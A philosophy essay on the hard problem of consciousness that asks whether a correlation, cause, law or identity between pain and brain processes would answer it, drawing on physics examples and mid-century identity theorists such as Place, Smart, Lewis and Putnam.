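# The Hard Problem of Consciousness: Would a Cause, an Identity or a Predictive Correlation Answer It?

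## What the hard problem asks, and what could count as an answer

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why experience accompanies the physical processes in a brain. A person looking at a ripe tomato detects light of certain wavelengths, distinguishes the tomato from the table behind it, and can name its colour and reach for it. The person also has an experience of red. Philosophers call this experience phenomenal consciousness, and most explain the term with a phrase that Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. There is something it is like to smell mothballs or have a toothache, but as far as anyone knows, there is nothing it is like to be a tomato.

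David Chalmers named the hard problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), but the puzzle is older. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to his critics two years later, he said the label caught on because everyone already knew about the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* surveys the responses, which include denying that there is any phenomenal consciousness to explain, reducing it to something the brain does, and panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree.

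Much of this disagreement is about what an answer would have to do. Suppose neuroscientists found a kind of brain activity that occurs when, and only when, a person is in pain. They might say that the activity predicts pain, produces pain, or is pain. A philosopher who would accept one of these claims as an answer may not consider another even an attempt at one.

### Pain, and the fibres that stand in for it

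Pain is the usual test case. The official definition of the International Association for the Study of Pain, revised in 2020, describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). The field has a separate word, nociception, for the activity that a damaging stimulus sets off in the nervous system.

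When someone stubs a toe, nerve endings called nociceptors respond to the threat of damage and send signals up two kinds of fibre. Aδ fibres have a thin insulating sheath and conduct at about 25 metres a second, while C fibres are thinner, have no sheath and conduct at about 1 metre a second, according to Michigan State University's *Pain and Nociception*, a chapter of a teaching text. Signals therefore travel the metre or so from toe to spinal cord in about 0.04 seconds along Aδ fibres and about a second along C fibres. The delay fits what people feel, a sharp, easily located pain followed by a dull, spreading one. From the spinal cord, the signals go to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to several regions of the cortex.

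Philosophers shortened all of this to "C-fibre firing" and asked whether pain is C-fibre firing. The phrase is bad neuroscience, because C fibres run through the body's nerves to the spinal cord and don't reach the brain, and pain fibres can be active without any pain. *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity* (2018) reports that, in recordings from single human nerve fibres, pinpricks that most people find sharp but not painful still activate nociceptors in the skin. Nociceptive signals also occur in patients under anaesthesia, and *The Consciousness of Pain* (2022) therefore warns that any measurement of activity supports only an inference about pain. The notes to the 2020 definition similarly warn that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. The task force's earlier draft went further, denying that pain could be "reduced to" activity in sensory pathways.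 The final wording drops that claim about what pain is and keeps the advice about evidence.

In *Closing the Gap on Pain* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Polger and the neuroscientist Kenneth Sufka sensibly advise readers of philosophy to treat "C-fibre" as a placeholder and read "neural process Φ" instead. Φ is whatever brain process a mature neuroscience would tie most closely to pain. The philosophical question then still stands, even though the physiology in the C-fibre example is wrong.

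### Why explaining a function is the easy part

In a 1995 paper, Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy and hard. The easy problems concern seven things a mind can do: discriminate, categorise and react to stimuli; integrate information; report mental states; access its own internal states; focus attention; control behaviour deliberately; and be awake rather than asleep. He expected the details to take a century or two to work out, but called these problems easy because he thought scientists already knew what kind of explanation to look for. Each is a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and a mechanism explains a function.

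The ability to say where it hurts shows how that works.

1. Say what the ability amounts to. When something crushes the toe, the person can say that it is the toe and not the knee.
2. Find the parts and what each of them does. Neighbouring receptors in the skin connect to neighbouring places in the thalamus and beyond, so each line keeps its identity all the way up, and the lines end in a map of the body's surface on the cortex.
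3. Show that parts working in this way produce the ability. Pressure on the toe excites the toe's stretch of the map and leaves the knee's alone, and a speech system with access to the map can give the right answer.

The link from map to speech is only a sketch here, but more work of the same kind would complete it, and nothing would then be left to explain. Someone who accepted the full account but still said it didn't explain how people can report where a pain is would have misunderstood the word "report".

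Chalmers thinks that throughout the sciences above physics, a reductive explanation shows how lower-level facts make a higher-level fact intelligible, with nothing further to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his version as a short deduction. The gene is, by definition, the unit of hereditary transmission. Decades of laboratory work established that regions of DNA are the unit of hereditary transmission. Therefore the gene is regions of DNA. Anyone who knows the definition and the finding can derive this identity. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers allows that a list of every molecular movement behind an act of learning might enlighten nobody, but he asks only that a reductive explanation remove the mystery.

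We can try the same deduction on pain. Suppose we know every step by which Φ detects damage, pulls the foot back, seizes attention and leads to the words "my toe hurts". We can still ask why all of that feels like anything, and why it feels like this and not like an itch. Chalmers argues that this question doesn't rest on a mistake about words. The hard problem is the question that remains after a complete mechanism has explained how the brain does something.

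Chalmers's own example from neuroscience was Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 proposal that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 cycles a second are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might bind separate pieces of information, such as an object's colour and its shape, into one representation. Chalmers argues that if they do, the theory explains binding but not why bound information is experienced, because it assumes the connection between binding and experience from the start.

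He gives a general reason why better neuroscience will not help. A physical account describes how things are arranged in space and time, how they change, and how they act on one another. From this structure and dynamics, he argues, one can derive "only more structure and dynamics". In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) makes the argument explicit. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness, so no physical account explains consciousness.

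Daniel Dennett, the best-known opponent, denies that anything is left to explain once the functions are explained. He finds only reactions and abilities in his own experience, and he imagines a vitalist, a believer in a special life force, worrying about the "hard problem" of life. Chalmers answers that real vitalists had no such worry. They doubted that chemistry alone could reproduce, adapt and metabolise, and they stopped doubting once biochemists showed that it could. The vitalists wanted functions explained, and nobody disputes that brains perform functions. This answer defeats the analogy, but it does not show that Dennett is wrong about experience. Chalmers admits that he cannot prove there is a further phenomenon. He reports informal surveys running two or three to one in his favour, which are evidence of how the matter strikes people but of little else.

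The claim about physics has also been challenged. Chalmers elsewhere defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that, on such a definition, a truth about structure already involves experience, so some truth about consciousness follows trivially from a structural one. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, answers that a small and well-motivated change to the premise blocks this inference. The problem seems to be one of definition, whereas the dispute with Dennett is more fundamental.

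The argument's conclusion is about explanation. Chalmers acknowledges that he needs a further premise to conclude that experience is not physical, namely that whatever lacks a physical explanation is not itself physical. Many materialists accept that the question about pain stays open after all the functions have been explained, but reject that premise. They say pain could be a brain process even if nobody can derive the feeling from the process.

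### A reductive explanation that works: the temperature of a gas

It helps to have a successful case on the table with the numbers in. Put N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule moving along one direction at speed v hits a wall and bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mv, and it returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v. Its average push on the wall is therefore mv²/L. Add up the pushes of all N molecules, divide by the wall's area L², and the pressure comes to p = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V is the volume L³ and the angle brackets mark an average. Molecules move in three directions, none of them special, so motion along this one direction carries a third of the average kinetic energy ⟨E⟩. Hence

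pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

Nothing in this derivation mentions temperature. It is Newton's mechanics applied to small balls. Independently, experimenters had measured how gases behave when someone heats or squeezes them, and their results fit the gas law

pV = NkT,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Set the right-hand sides equal and N drops out:

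⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

At 300 K, a warm room, the average kinetic energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. For nitrogen, that is a speed of roughly 520 metres a second. The explanation also shows why a sealed can is dangerous near a fire. Heating the gas from 300 K to 330 K raises the average energy by a tenth. The molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure also rises by a tenth.

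By itself, though, the equation shows only that two quantities vary in proportion. A critic could accept it and still insist that temperature and molecular energy are different things. Chalmers answers this objection by appealing to the concept of temperature. Temperature in a gas is whatever rises when you heat it, drives up the pressure, flows from hot to cold and so on. The average energy of the molecules does all of this, which leaves nothing for a separate temperature to do. He treats heat in the same way, as the thing that fire causes and that makes metals expand.

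Heat also causes a sensation of warmth, and the physicist's account of heat, though a model of scientific success, does not explain that sensation. Chalmers remarks that in practice we settle for a correlation between the molecular motion and the sensation and get on with physics, because otherwise the rest of science would have to wait for a theory of consciousness.

The equation is also limited to ordinary gases, thin enough that their molecules barely interact and warm enough that quantum effects don't matter. The radiation inside an empty oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. Chalmers notes that different media realise temperature differently and that each needs its own explanation. Similarly, "pain is Φ" may hold for human brains but not for an octopus.

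### Four things one might be told about pain

The weakest candidate is a *correlation*, in which a brain state and an experience occur together reliably enough that we can predict one from the other. Researchers have already found some for pain. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) summarises four studies in which a pattern of activity in functional MRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, distinguished bodily pain from harmless warmth, the anticipation of pain and the memory of pain in 90 to 100 per cent of the people tested. The pattern corresponded more closely to what people felt than to the stimulus.

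Such a correlation is known to hold only where it has been tested. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp in 161 healthy people during brief painful stimuli, tested them again four weeks later, and replicated the experiment in another 111. Brain activity was consistently related to changes in one person's pain, but not to differences in pain between people. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, did find a replicable correlation between brain activity and differences in people's pain sensitivity, using functional MRI and 1,046 participants from six datasets. The two results need not conflict, because the methods measure different signals. But a doctor who wants to judge pain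 from a scan has to know whether the correlation is with changes within one person or differences between people.

Doctors most want to infer pain from brain activity in patients who cannot report it, where nobody can check the inference. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, applied brain signatures of pain derived from adults to newborns, who cannot rate their pain. Inferring a newborn's pain this way assumes that the correlation found in adults also holds in an immature brain. A correlation also does not settle whether the activity causes the pain, is the pain, or merely shares a cause with it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

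A *causal mechanism* gives more, because it identifies the parts and activities in the brain that bring the pain about, so that changing them changes the pain. *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain* (Sanders, 2026) describes three patients who found lasting relief after a week in which researchers mapped their brains to work out where to stimulate. Results from three patients without a comparison group do not establish a treatment, but they are the right kind of evidence for a causal mechanism because researchers intervened and the pain changed.

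Mechanisms can also account for the components of pain in some detail. Polger and Sufka describe an experiment in which volunteers held a hand in hot water while hypnotic suggestion changed the unpleasantness of the pain but not its intensity. Blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose and fell with the unpleasantness. When a similar experiment changed the intensity but not the unpleasantness, the strongest change was in the primary somatosensory cortex, which holds the body map. A 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged that region and its neighbour on the right side came close to showing this separation between intensity and unpleasantness. A laser pulse to his left hand, three times as strong as one that hurt his foot, caused no pain that he could describe or locate, only a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and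 shoulder that he wanted to avoid.

I think this is clearly progress on pain. Chalmers would agree, since he allows that such work explains how experience is structured, but he objects that it takes for granted that experience exists. A causal answer also faces a logical difficulty, because a cause is normally distinct from its effect. If Φ causes pain, then pain is something over and above Φ, and one can ask why Φ has that effect. An intervention alone cannot settle whether Φ causes pain or is pain, because stopping Φ stops the pain either way.

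Chalmers himself prefers a *psychophysical law*, which links physical states to experiences without making them the same thing. Such a law might be worded just like the correlation, "wherever there is a process of kind Φ, there is pain", but it also covers cases that nobody has observed, including newborns and animals, and it would support claims about what someone would have felt had their brain been in another state. Psychophysics already has more modest rules of a similar kind. Polger and Sufka cite a finding that pain ratings grow as a power of the stimulus's strength, with an exponent between 3.0 and 3.5, so doubling the stimulus makes the rating about eight to eleven times as high. That rule relates stimuli to ratings, whereas Chalmers's laws would relate physical processes to experiences and be as basic as the laws of physics.

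Chalmers accepts that nothing would explain the basic laws linking physical processes to experience. He compares them to charge, which nineteenth-century physicists took as fundamental after Maxwell and others failed to explain electromagnetism mechanically. No one now complains that physicists cannot say why charge exists. He also concedes that a theory of this kind would stay more speculative than others, because no experiment that several observers could check would test it conclusively. Researchers would have to choose between such theories largely by their simplicity and coherence.

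The remaining candidate is an *identity*, on which "pain" and "Φ" are two descriptions of the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" are. This permits the strongest inferences. If pain is Φ, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so they start and stop together, one cannot be stronger while the other is weaker, and neither could exist without the other. Evidence can refute such a claim. "Pain is nociceptor firing" is false because nociceptors fire in anaesthetised patients who feel nothing. On this view Φ does not give rise to pain, so researchers do not have to explain how it could.

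Polger and Sufka therefore think that an identity would decisively answer why Φ and pain go together. The identity would still have to be justified, but they see no special obstacle to that. Anyone who accepts atomic theory accepts that gold is the element with atomic number 79, because the identity is part of the theory. They concede that neuroscience has no general theory of that sort yet, and offer their account of pain as a sketch of a mechanism, with evolutionary biology as the background. This concession matters because in chemistry the background theory justifies the step from "these go together" to "these are the same", and for pain that step is in dispute. A justified identity would also commit us to saying that a creature without Φ cannot be in pain, however it behaves. Anyone unwilling to say that of an octopus could claim only that human pain is Φ, much as physicists equate temperature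 with mean molecular energy only in ordinary gases. That narrower identity leaves open whether the octopus can be in pain.

Chalmers asks a solution to explain how and why physical processes are accompanied by experience. He distinguishes two questions that people often confuse: whether consciousness is a physical process, and whether physical principles that don't mention consciousness can explain it. For the temperature of a gas, physicists have both the identity and the explanation. But someone might establish that pain is Φ and still be unable to derive the feeling from any amount of physiology. Whether that would answer the hard problem, or would only be a well-confirmed correlation called an identity, depends on what grounds scientists had for accepting identities elsewhere, and on whether they could always derive them.

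## How science moves from correlation to identity, and the first mind–brain identity theory (1948–1967)

In the 1950s, when philosophers first defended the claim that sensations are brain processes, the leading account of scientific explanation gave little weight to the difference between a cause, an identity and a reliable correlation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions in which it happened.

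One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The conditions are the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water. The laws cover how much glass and mercury expand with heat and how poorly glass conducts it. We can deduce from the conditions and the laws together that the mercury will drop and then rise.

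Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for explaining an event. The premises must logically entail that the event occurs, include a general law that the deduction needs, be testable by observation, and be true. Laws can be explained in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth.

On this model, a prediction has the same form as an explanation and differs only in timing. We explain the mercury's movement if we find the premises after seeing it move, and we predict it if we have the premises beforehand.

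The model implies, surprisingly, that a reliable correlation can explain pain, provided it is a law and not an accident. Suppose it is a law that whenever Φ occurs in a brain, its owner is in pain, and that Φ is now occurring in Ann's brain. It follows that Ann is in pain. This argument meets all four requirements, so it explains her pain. One could still ask why the law holds, but under the model the only way to answer is to derive it from a broader law.

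An identity, on the other hand, explains nothing by itself. The economist and logician W. S. Jevons wrote that we explain shooting stars by showing that they are identical with portions of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this explains the streak in the sky only if we also know the laws by which friction produces heat and light.

### The flagpole and the barometer

Philosophers soon found counterexamples to the model. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, reviews several, including one that Sylvain Bromberger raised in the early 1960s. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, long, because light travels in straight lines. This derivation explains the shadow's length. But we can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, as 17.3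 × tan 30°, or 10 metres. Both calculations meet the model's four requirements, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

Similarly, where storms reliably follow a sharp fall in the barometer, the fall is a good basis for a forecast. But low air pressure causes both, so jamming the needle will not prevent the storm. Kitcher also mentions a magician who casts a spell over some table salt. All salt with a spell on it dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with it.

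The model also fails in the other direction. Michael Scriven described a mayor who develops paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain, because nobody treated his syphilis. The lack of treatment seems to explain his paresis, but it would have been useless for predicting it, because few people with untreated syphilis ever develop paresis.

The deduction from Φ to Ann's pain would succeed whether Φ is the pain or only accompanies it, and could therefore be like the forecast from the barometer. Physicists have had to decide whether other correlated things were identical or only occurred together.

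### Light and electromagnetic waves

In the early 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out what follows if changing magnetic fields produce electric fields and changing electric fields produce magnetic ones. Each keeps regenerating the other, and the pair travels as a wave. In modern notation, a wave travelling in one direction through empty space obeys

∂²E/∂x² = μ₀ε₀ ∂²E/∂t²,

where E is the strength of the electric field, x is distance, t is time, and μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that fix how strongly currents and charges act on one another. Any wave that obeys an equation of this form moves at a speed of 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

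Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had found the quantity Maxwell needed in the 1850s by storing charge in a jar, measuring the force it exerted, and then discharging the jar through a coil that deflected a magnet. Maxwell remarked that the only use of light in the experiment was to see the instruments. From their result he calculated a speed of about 310,740 kilometres a second for electromagnetic waves. Hippolyte Fizeau had timed light with a rotating toothed wheel, and Maxwell gave Fizeau's result as 314,858 kilometres a second. The two figures differ by 1.3 per cent, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

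The match was striking but not enough to establish an identity. Both figures were higher than the modern value of 299,792 kilometres per second, and different things can travel at the same speed. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two neutron stars that collided about 130 million light years away. Gamma rays from the collision arrived less than two seconds later, but physicists did not conclude that gravitational waves are light.

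Physicists accepted that light is an electromagnetic wave because so much else followed from Maxwell's equations. The equations imply that electromagnetic waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and experiments on polarised light had already shown that light does too. In 1875 Hendrik Lorentz derived the laws for how much light a surface reflects and lets through. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz used electric sparks to make long electromagnetic waves and showed that they reflect, refract and polarise. Around 1900 experimenters measured the tiny pressure that light exerts, which Maxwell had predicted.

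Even an apparent failure of Maxwell's theory turned into support for it. According to the theory, how much a transparent substance bends light depends on how it responds to an electric field. Water's response to a steady field gives a refractive index of about 9, but the measured index is 1.33. The two differ because water molecules turn to follow a steady field but cannot keep up with the field in visible light, which reverses hundreds of trillions of times a second.

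By then physicists could derive nearly all the known behavior of light from the behavior of electromagnetic waves. Someone could still have insisted that light is a separate thing that always accompanies the waves, but that thing would have had to follow the same path at the same speed and have no effects of its own.

### Heat and electricity in metals

In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and in nearly the same proportion. The modern law, which the Cambridge teaching page DoITPoMS's *Thermal conduction metals* sets out, also includes temperature:

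κ/σ = LT.

Here κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity, T the temperature in kelvins, and L a constant of about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin. Copper conducts heat about 11 times as well as lead and electricity about 12 times as well. Given only copper's electrical conductivity at room temperature, 5.96 × 10⁷ siemens per metre, the law predicts a thermal conductivity of about 426 watts per metre per kelvin, and the measured value is about 400. An engineer could therefore use a battery and an ammeter to estimate how well a metal pan conducts heat, without heating it.

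Nobody concludes that thermal and electrical conductivity are the same property. Electrons carry the charge and most of the heat through a metal, so whatever obstructs them reduces both conductivities. This theory explains the correlation while treating the two properties as distinct, and it predicts where the correlation will fail. Diamond, for example, has almost no free electrons and hardly conducts electricity, yet it conducts heat several times better than copper because vibrations of the crystal carry the heat. The encyclopedia article *Wiedemann–Franz law* describes stranger exceptions. In a 2016 study of tiny beams of vanadium dioxide, the electrons carried much less heat than the law predicts. A 2025 study found that in very pure, cold graphene one conductivity rises as the other falls.

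The strength of the correlation does not distinguish the two cases. The speeds Maxwell compared, those of light and electromagnetic waves, agreed to within 1.3 per cent. The Wiedemann–Franz law, which relates a metal's thermal and electrical conductivity, is usually right to within about 10 per cent for ordinary metals. Even if every metal had obeyed it exactly, the electron theory would still have described conducting heat and conducting electricity as two abilities with a common source. Electromagnetic theory, by contrast, accounted for what light does without treating light as something separate from the waves.

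The philosopher Herbert Feigl classified such cases in a long 1958 essay, which he reissued as a book with a postscript (Feigl, 1967, *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*). The Wiedemann–Franz law lets us pick out the same metal by either of two distinct properties, its thermal or its electrical conductivity. Feigl calls the identity of the metal nomological, meaning that it rests on an empirical law. "Light is electromagnetic radiation" is a theoretical identity, which rests on the postulates of a theory. Such an identity has to be discovered, but Feigl adds that it can come to look like a mere definition once people are used to deriving the familiar facts from the theory.

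### Place's test

Before philosophers developed their theory that experiences are brain events, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1933 that "a perfect correlation is identity", but hardly anyone took up the idea. Place, the British philosopher and psychologist who revived it, recounts this in *Identity Theories*, a later encyclopedia entry. He thinks the idea didn't catch on partly because Boring seemed committed to brain events that are literally green or sour.

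Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) holds that identity takes more than correlation. Place denies that talk about pains means the same as talk about brains, since people can describe their pains without knowing that they have a brain. He compares "consciousness is a brain process" with "his table is an old packing case", which you learn by looking at the table, not from the meaning of the word "table". He calls this the "is" of composition, as opposed to the "is" of definition in "a square is an equilateral rectangle". According to Soames's *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, the early identity theorists left it to neuroscientists to find out which brain process it was, and set out to show that no conceptual objection ruled the identity out.

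When do two sets of observations count as observations of the same event? We can walk into a cloud and find the droplets, but people introspecting on a pain will never notice nerve impulses crossing synapses, however closely they attend to it. Place thinks lightning is a better comparison, because staring at a flash will never reveal electric charges, yet scientists say that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Constant correlation is not enough to justify this claim. The height of the tides varies systematically with the phases of the moon, but nobody treats a record of tides as a record of the moon.

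Place answers that the scientific observations, set in the right theory, must give "an immediate explanation" of what ordinary observers report. Charges moving through the air produce the kind of light that makes people report a flash. The moon, by contrast, acts on the tides, which are what the person with the measuring pole observes.

Place's test depends heavily on the word "immediate". The electric discharge also reaches the observer indirectly, through light. The cases differ because the person at the shore is measuring the water, whereas the person watching the storm is not reporting on the light. The test therefore assumes that we already know what each set of observations is about. We do know this for lightning and tides, but for pain it is part of the dispute.

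To apply the test to consciousness, we have to explain what people say when they introspect. The physiologist Charles Sherrington thought this was hopeless, because nothing in the electrical activity of the cortex resembles the bright disc we see when we look at the sun. Place calls this reasoning the phenomenological fallacy. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light. They aren't describing a green object on an inner screen. Similarly, to explain why a stationary light seems to move, physiologists have to show that the brain process behind the report is the sort that normally occurs when the person watches a moving object.

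### Smart's appeal to simplicity

Place had worked out his view in discussions at the University of Adelaide, where J. J. C. Smart ran the philosophy department. Smart took longer to be convinced, but his *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) gave the theory its best-known defence. He held that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, not composed of them. "You cannot correlate something with itself," he wrote. His example was a burglar, whom we can correlate with his footprints but not with himself.

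On this view, neuroscientists correlate two sets of observations, people's reports and instrument readings. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, still recommend identity as the simplest way to make sense of such findings. They also argue that a materialist cannot treat the brain process researchers are looking for as the cause of the pain. A cause is distinct from its effect, so the pain would have to be a further brain process, and researchers would need to look for that one instead.

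Smart's main reason for the theory was Occam's razor, the principle that we should not multiply entities without need. He expected physics and chemistry to explain everything else about an organism, so sensations, if they were not brain processes, would be left over as what Feigl called "nomological danglers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains the image as one of correlations hanging off the net of physical law. Smart found the laws behind these correlations as odd as the danglers, because they would relate a simple sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas the basic laws that physicists know relate simple things such as particles. He admitted that this view was "largely a confession of faith".

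Smart worried most about the objection that sensations might have extra mental properties even if they are brain processes. If a sensation of yellow is a brain process, people still have to pick it out by some feature, and the yellowness they notice doesn't seem to be a physical feature of the brain. Smart replied that "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in me like what goes on when I really see an orange in good light. The speaker leaves open what that something is, just as a person who says "someone is in the room" may be talking about a doctor without knowing it. The reply works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart was not sure that they can.

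He thought evidence could show that sensations depend on the brain and not on the heart, liver or kidneys. But he thought no conceivable experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes produce sensations that have no effects of their own. He compared this choice to the one Victorian geologists faced when the naturalist Philip Gosse claimed that God had made the earth a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No observation can refute Gosse's claim, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts about the rocks unexplained.

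Woodward (2024) argues in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* that a hypothesis's simplicity is not evidence that it is true, and neither is how well it would explain things if it were true. On his view, scientists have to list the rival explanations and look for evidence against all but one. By that standard, Smart has given no evidence against epiphenomenalism, since he says there can be none. But Gosse's hypothesis is awkward for Woodward, because geologists reject it without hesitation even though no fossil could count against it.

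Richard Brandt objected more directly to the appeal to economy, arguing in 1960 that the identity theory was not clearly more economical than a certain kind of dualism. An identity theorist will need one identity for pain, another for itches and another for the smell of mothballs, which may come to as many statements as the dualist has laws. Whether the list of identities is really shorter depends on whether we simply have to accept each identity as a fact, as we do each basic law. A dualist of Chalmers's sort hopes for a few basic laws that cover every experience, so Smart's comparison with Gosse works best against a dualist with a long list of laws.

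### Lewis's argument from causal roles

David Lewis thought the theory had a stronger foundation than economy. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, reasons like this:

1. What makes a state an experience of a certain kind is its causal role, its typical causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people wince and complain.
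2. Physical science can account for all physical events without mentioning anything non-physical. So nothing non-physical has any effect on them.
3. Wincing and complaining are physical events, so the state that causes them is physical.
4. Therefore experiences are physical states. As far as anyone can tell, only neural states could fill these roles, so experiences are neural states.

He illustrates this with a combination lock on a bicycle chain. We call the lock unlocked when it is in whatever state results from setting the combination and lets the lock open when we pull it. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. For these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up, and nobody asks for a further law that connects the two. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, quotes a version of the same argument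 for the temperature of a gas.

Lewis's argument is also a reply to epiphenomenalism, which Smart could only call extravagant. A machine's "power on" light may correlate perfectly with the current that drives the motor, but the light does not make the motor go. Likewise, any non-physical correlates of brain states would not cause behavior. Since pain by definition makes people wince, those correlates could not be pains.

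The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Some dualists reject the second because they think non-physical experiences move our limbs. Lewis respects them for taking a position that science could refute, and he expects science to refute it. Chalmers would reject the first premise, since he accepts a definition by causal role for temperature but not for pain. Lewis doesn't claim to prove this premise. He says it preserves what was right in behaviourism, the view that talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour, while allowing for a perfect actor who only pretends to be in pain and a paralysed person who cannot show it. Those are reasons to prefer it to behaviourism, but they don't show that the causal role is all there is to pain. If it were, the hard problem would not arise.

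### The correlation objection

The most persistent objection to the identity theory came from Kim, in *On the psycho-physical identity theory* (1966), and he argued for it again with Brandt the following year. Kim argued that any observation that would confirm or refute "pain is Φ" would do the same to "people are in pain when, and only when, Φ occurs in their brains", so the identity claim has no factual content beyond the correlation. Neuroscientists who already knew that pain and Φ always occur together would therefore discover nothing new by concluding that pain is Φ.

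Smart had already granted that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism. He concluded that simplicity should settle the choice, whereas Kim and Brandt concluded that there was no factual question left to settle.

If factual content means observable consequences, though, the objection applies equally to light. No experiment distinguishes "light is electromagnetic radiation" from "light always exactly accompanies electromagnetic radiation". Anyone who accepts the objection in general has to say that Maxwell's identity added nothing to a correlation, but physicists don't treat it that way. A metal's thermal and electrical conductivities are also correlated, and nobody identifies them. The evidence for an identity must therefore include more than the correlation. For light, it included a theory from which physicists could derive how light behaves.

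Place had asked for the same thing ten years before Kim's paper. According to course notes on Place from the MIT Open Learning Library, establishing that consciousness is a brain process requires observations of the brain that explain what people observe by introspection. Neuroscientists would have to show how Φ leads someone to say that the pain is dull, that it is in the left foot and that it is getting worse. A long table of brain states and the matching reports would not be enough, just as a table of moons and tides would not explain the tides.

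But Place's test requires an explanation of reports, and explaining how a brain produces the words "it's a dull pain" is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense. An epiphenomenalist can accept the whole mechanism and add that a feeling accompanies it. Place's test gives the identity theorist better grounds than a correlation alone would, but it does not rule out epiphenomenalism.

Physicists would dismiss a separate "light" that accompanied electromagnetic waves but did nothing, because the only reason to believe in it would be effects that the waves already produce. An epiphenomenalist can answer that feelings are different, since we believe in pain because we feel it, and not because we need it to explain why people wince. A serious difficulty with this answer is that, on epiphenomenalism, the feeling plays no part in making anyone say that they feel it.

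Feigl saw that the comparison with light was imperfect. In the physicist's identities, any observer can apply both descriptions, but "Pain is Φ" connects something that one person knows by having it with something that anyone can in principle measure. Feigl warned against treating this as just another theoretical identity, though he argued that it could still be true. On his view, a brain scientist of the distant future who described certain processes in Feigl's cortex would be describing what Feigl knew by living through it. In the preface to the reissue, Feigl reported second and third thoughts but still called the basic idea scientifically plausible, provided it was stated more carefully. Place's later claim that Feigl had recanted by 1967 is therefore too strong.

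### Putnam and the octopus

Hilary Putnam's objection was more influential at the time. In 1967 he pointed out that if pain is one kind of brain state, every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all need it, although their brains differ greatly and the octopus's evolved separately from ours. Putnam thought it much more likely that creatures with different brains share a way of functioning. He had already compared minds with computing machines, whose states we can describe by what they do in the program without saying what the machine is made of. On his view pain is a functional state of this sort, which different physical states can realise in different animals. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Closer To Truth's *Mind-Brain Identity* calls it the most common objection to the identity theory and says the theory is no longer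 a major contender in its original form.

Lewis could reply that his conclusion about the bicycle lock applied only to locks of that kind. "Pain" may pick out one physical state in people and another in octopuses, as "unlocked" picks out different arrangements in a bicycle lock and a bank vault. This saves the identity for human beings, but octopus pain and human pain would then be different physical states with a similar role. If they also feel alike, Block argues, a physicalist has to find a physical similarity that explains why, and saying that each state fills the role of pain in its own species does not identify one.

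## Why pain was said to differ from heat (1972–1996)

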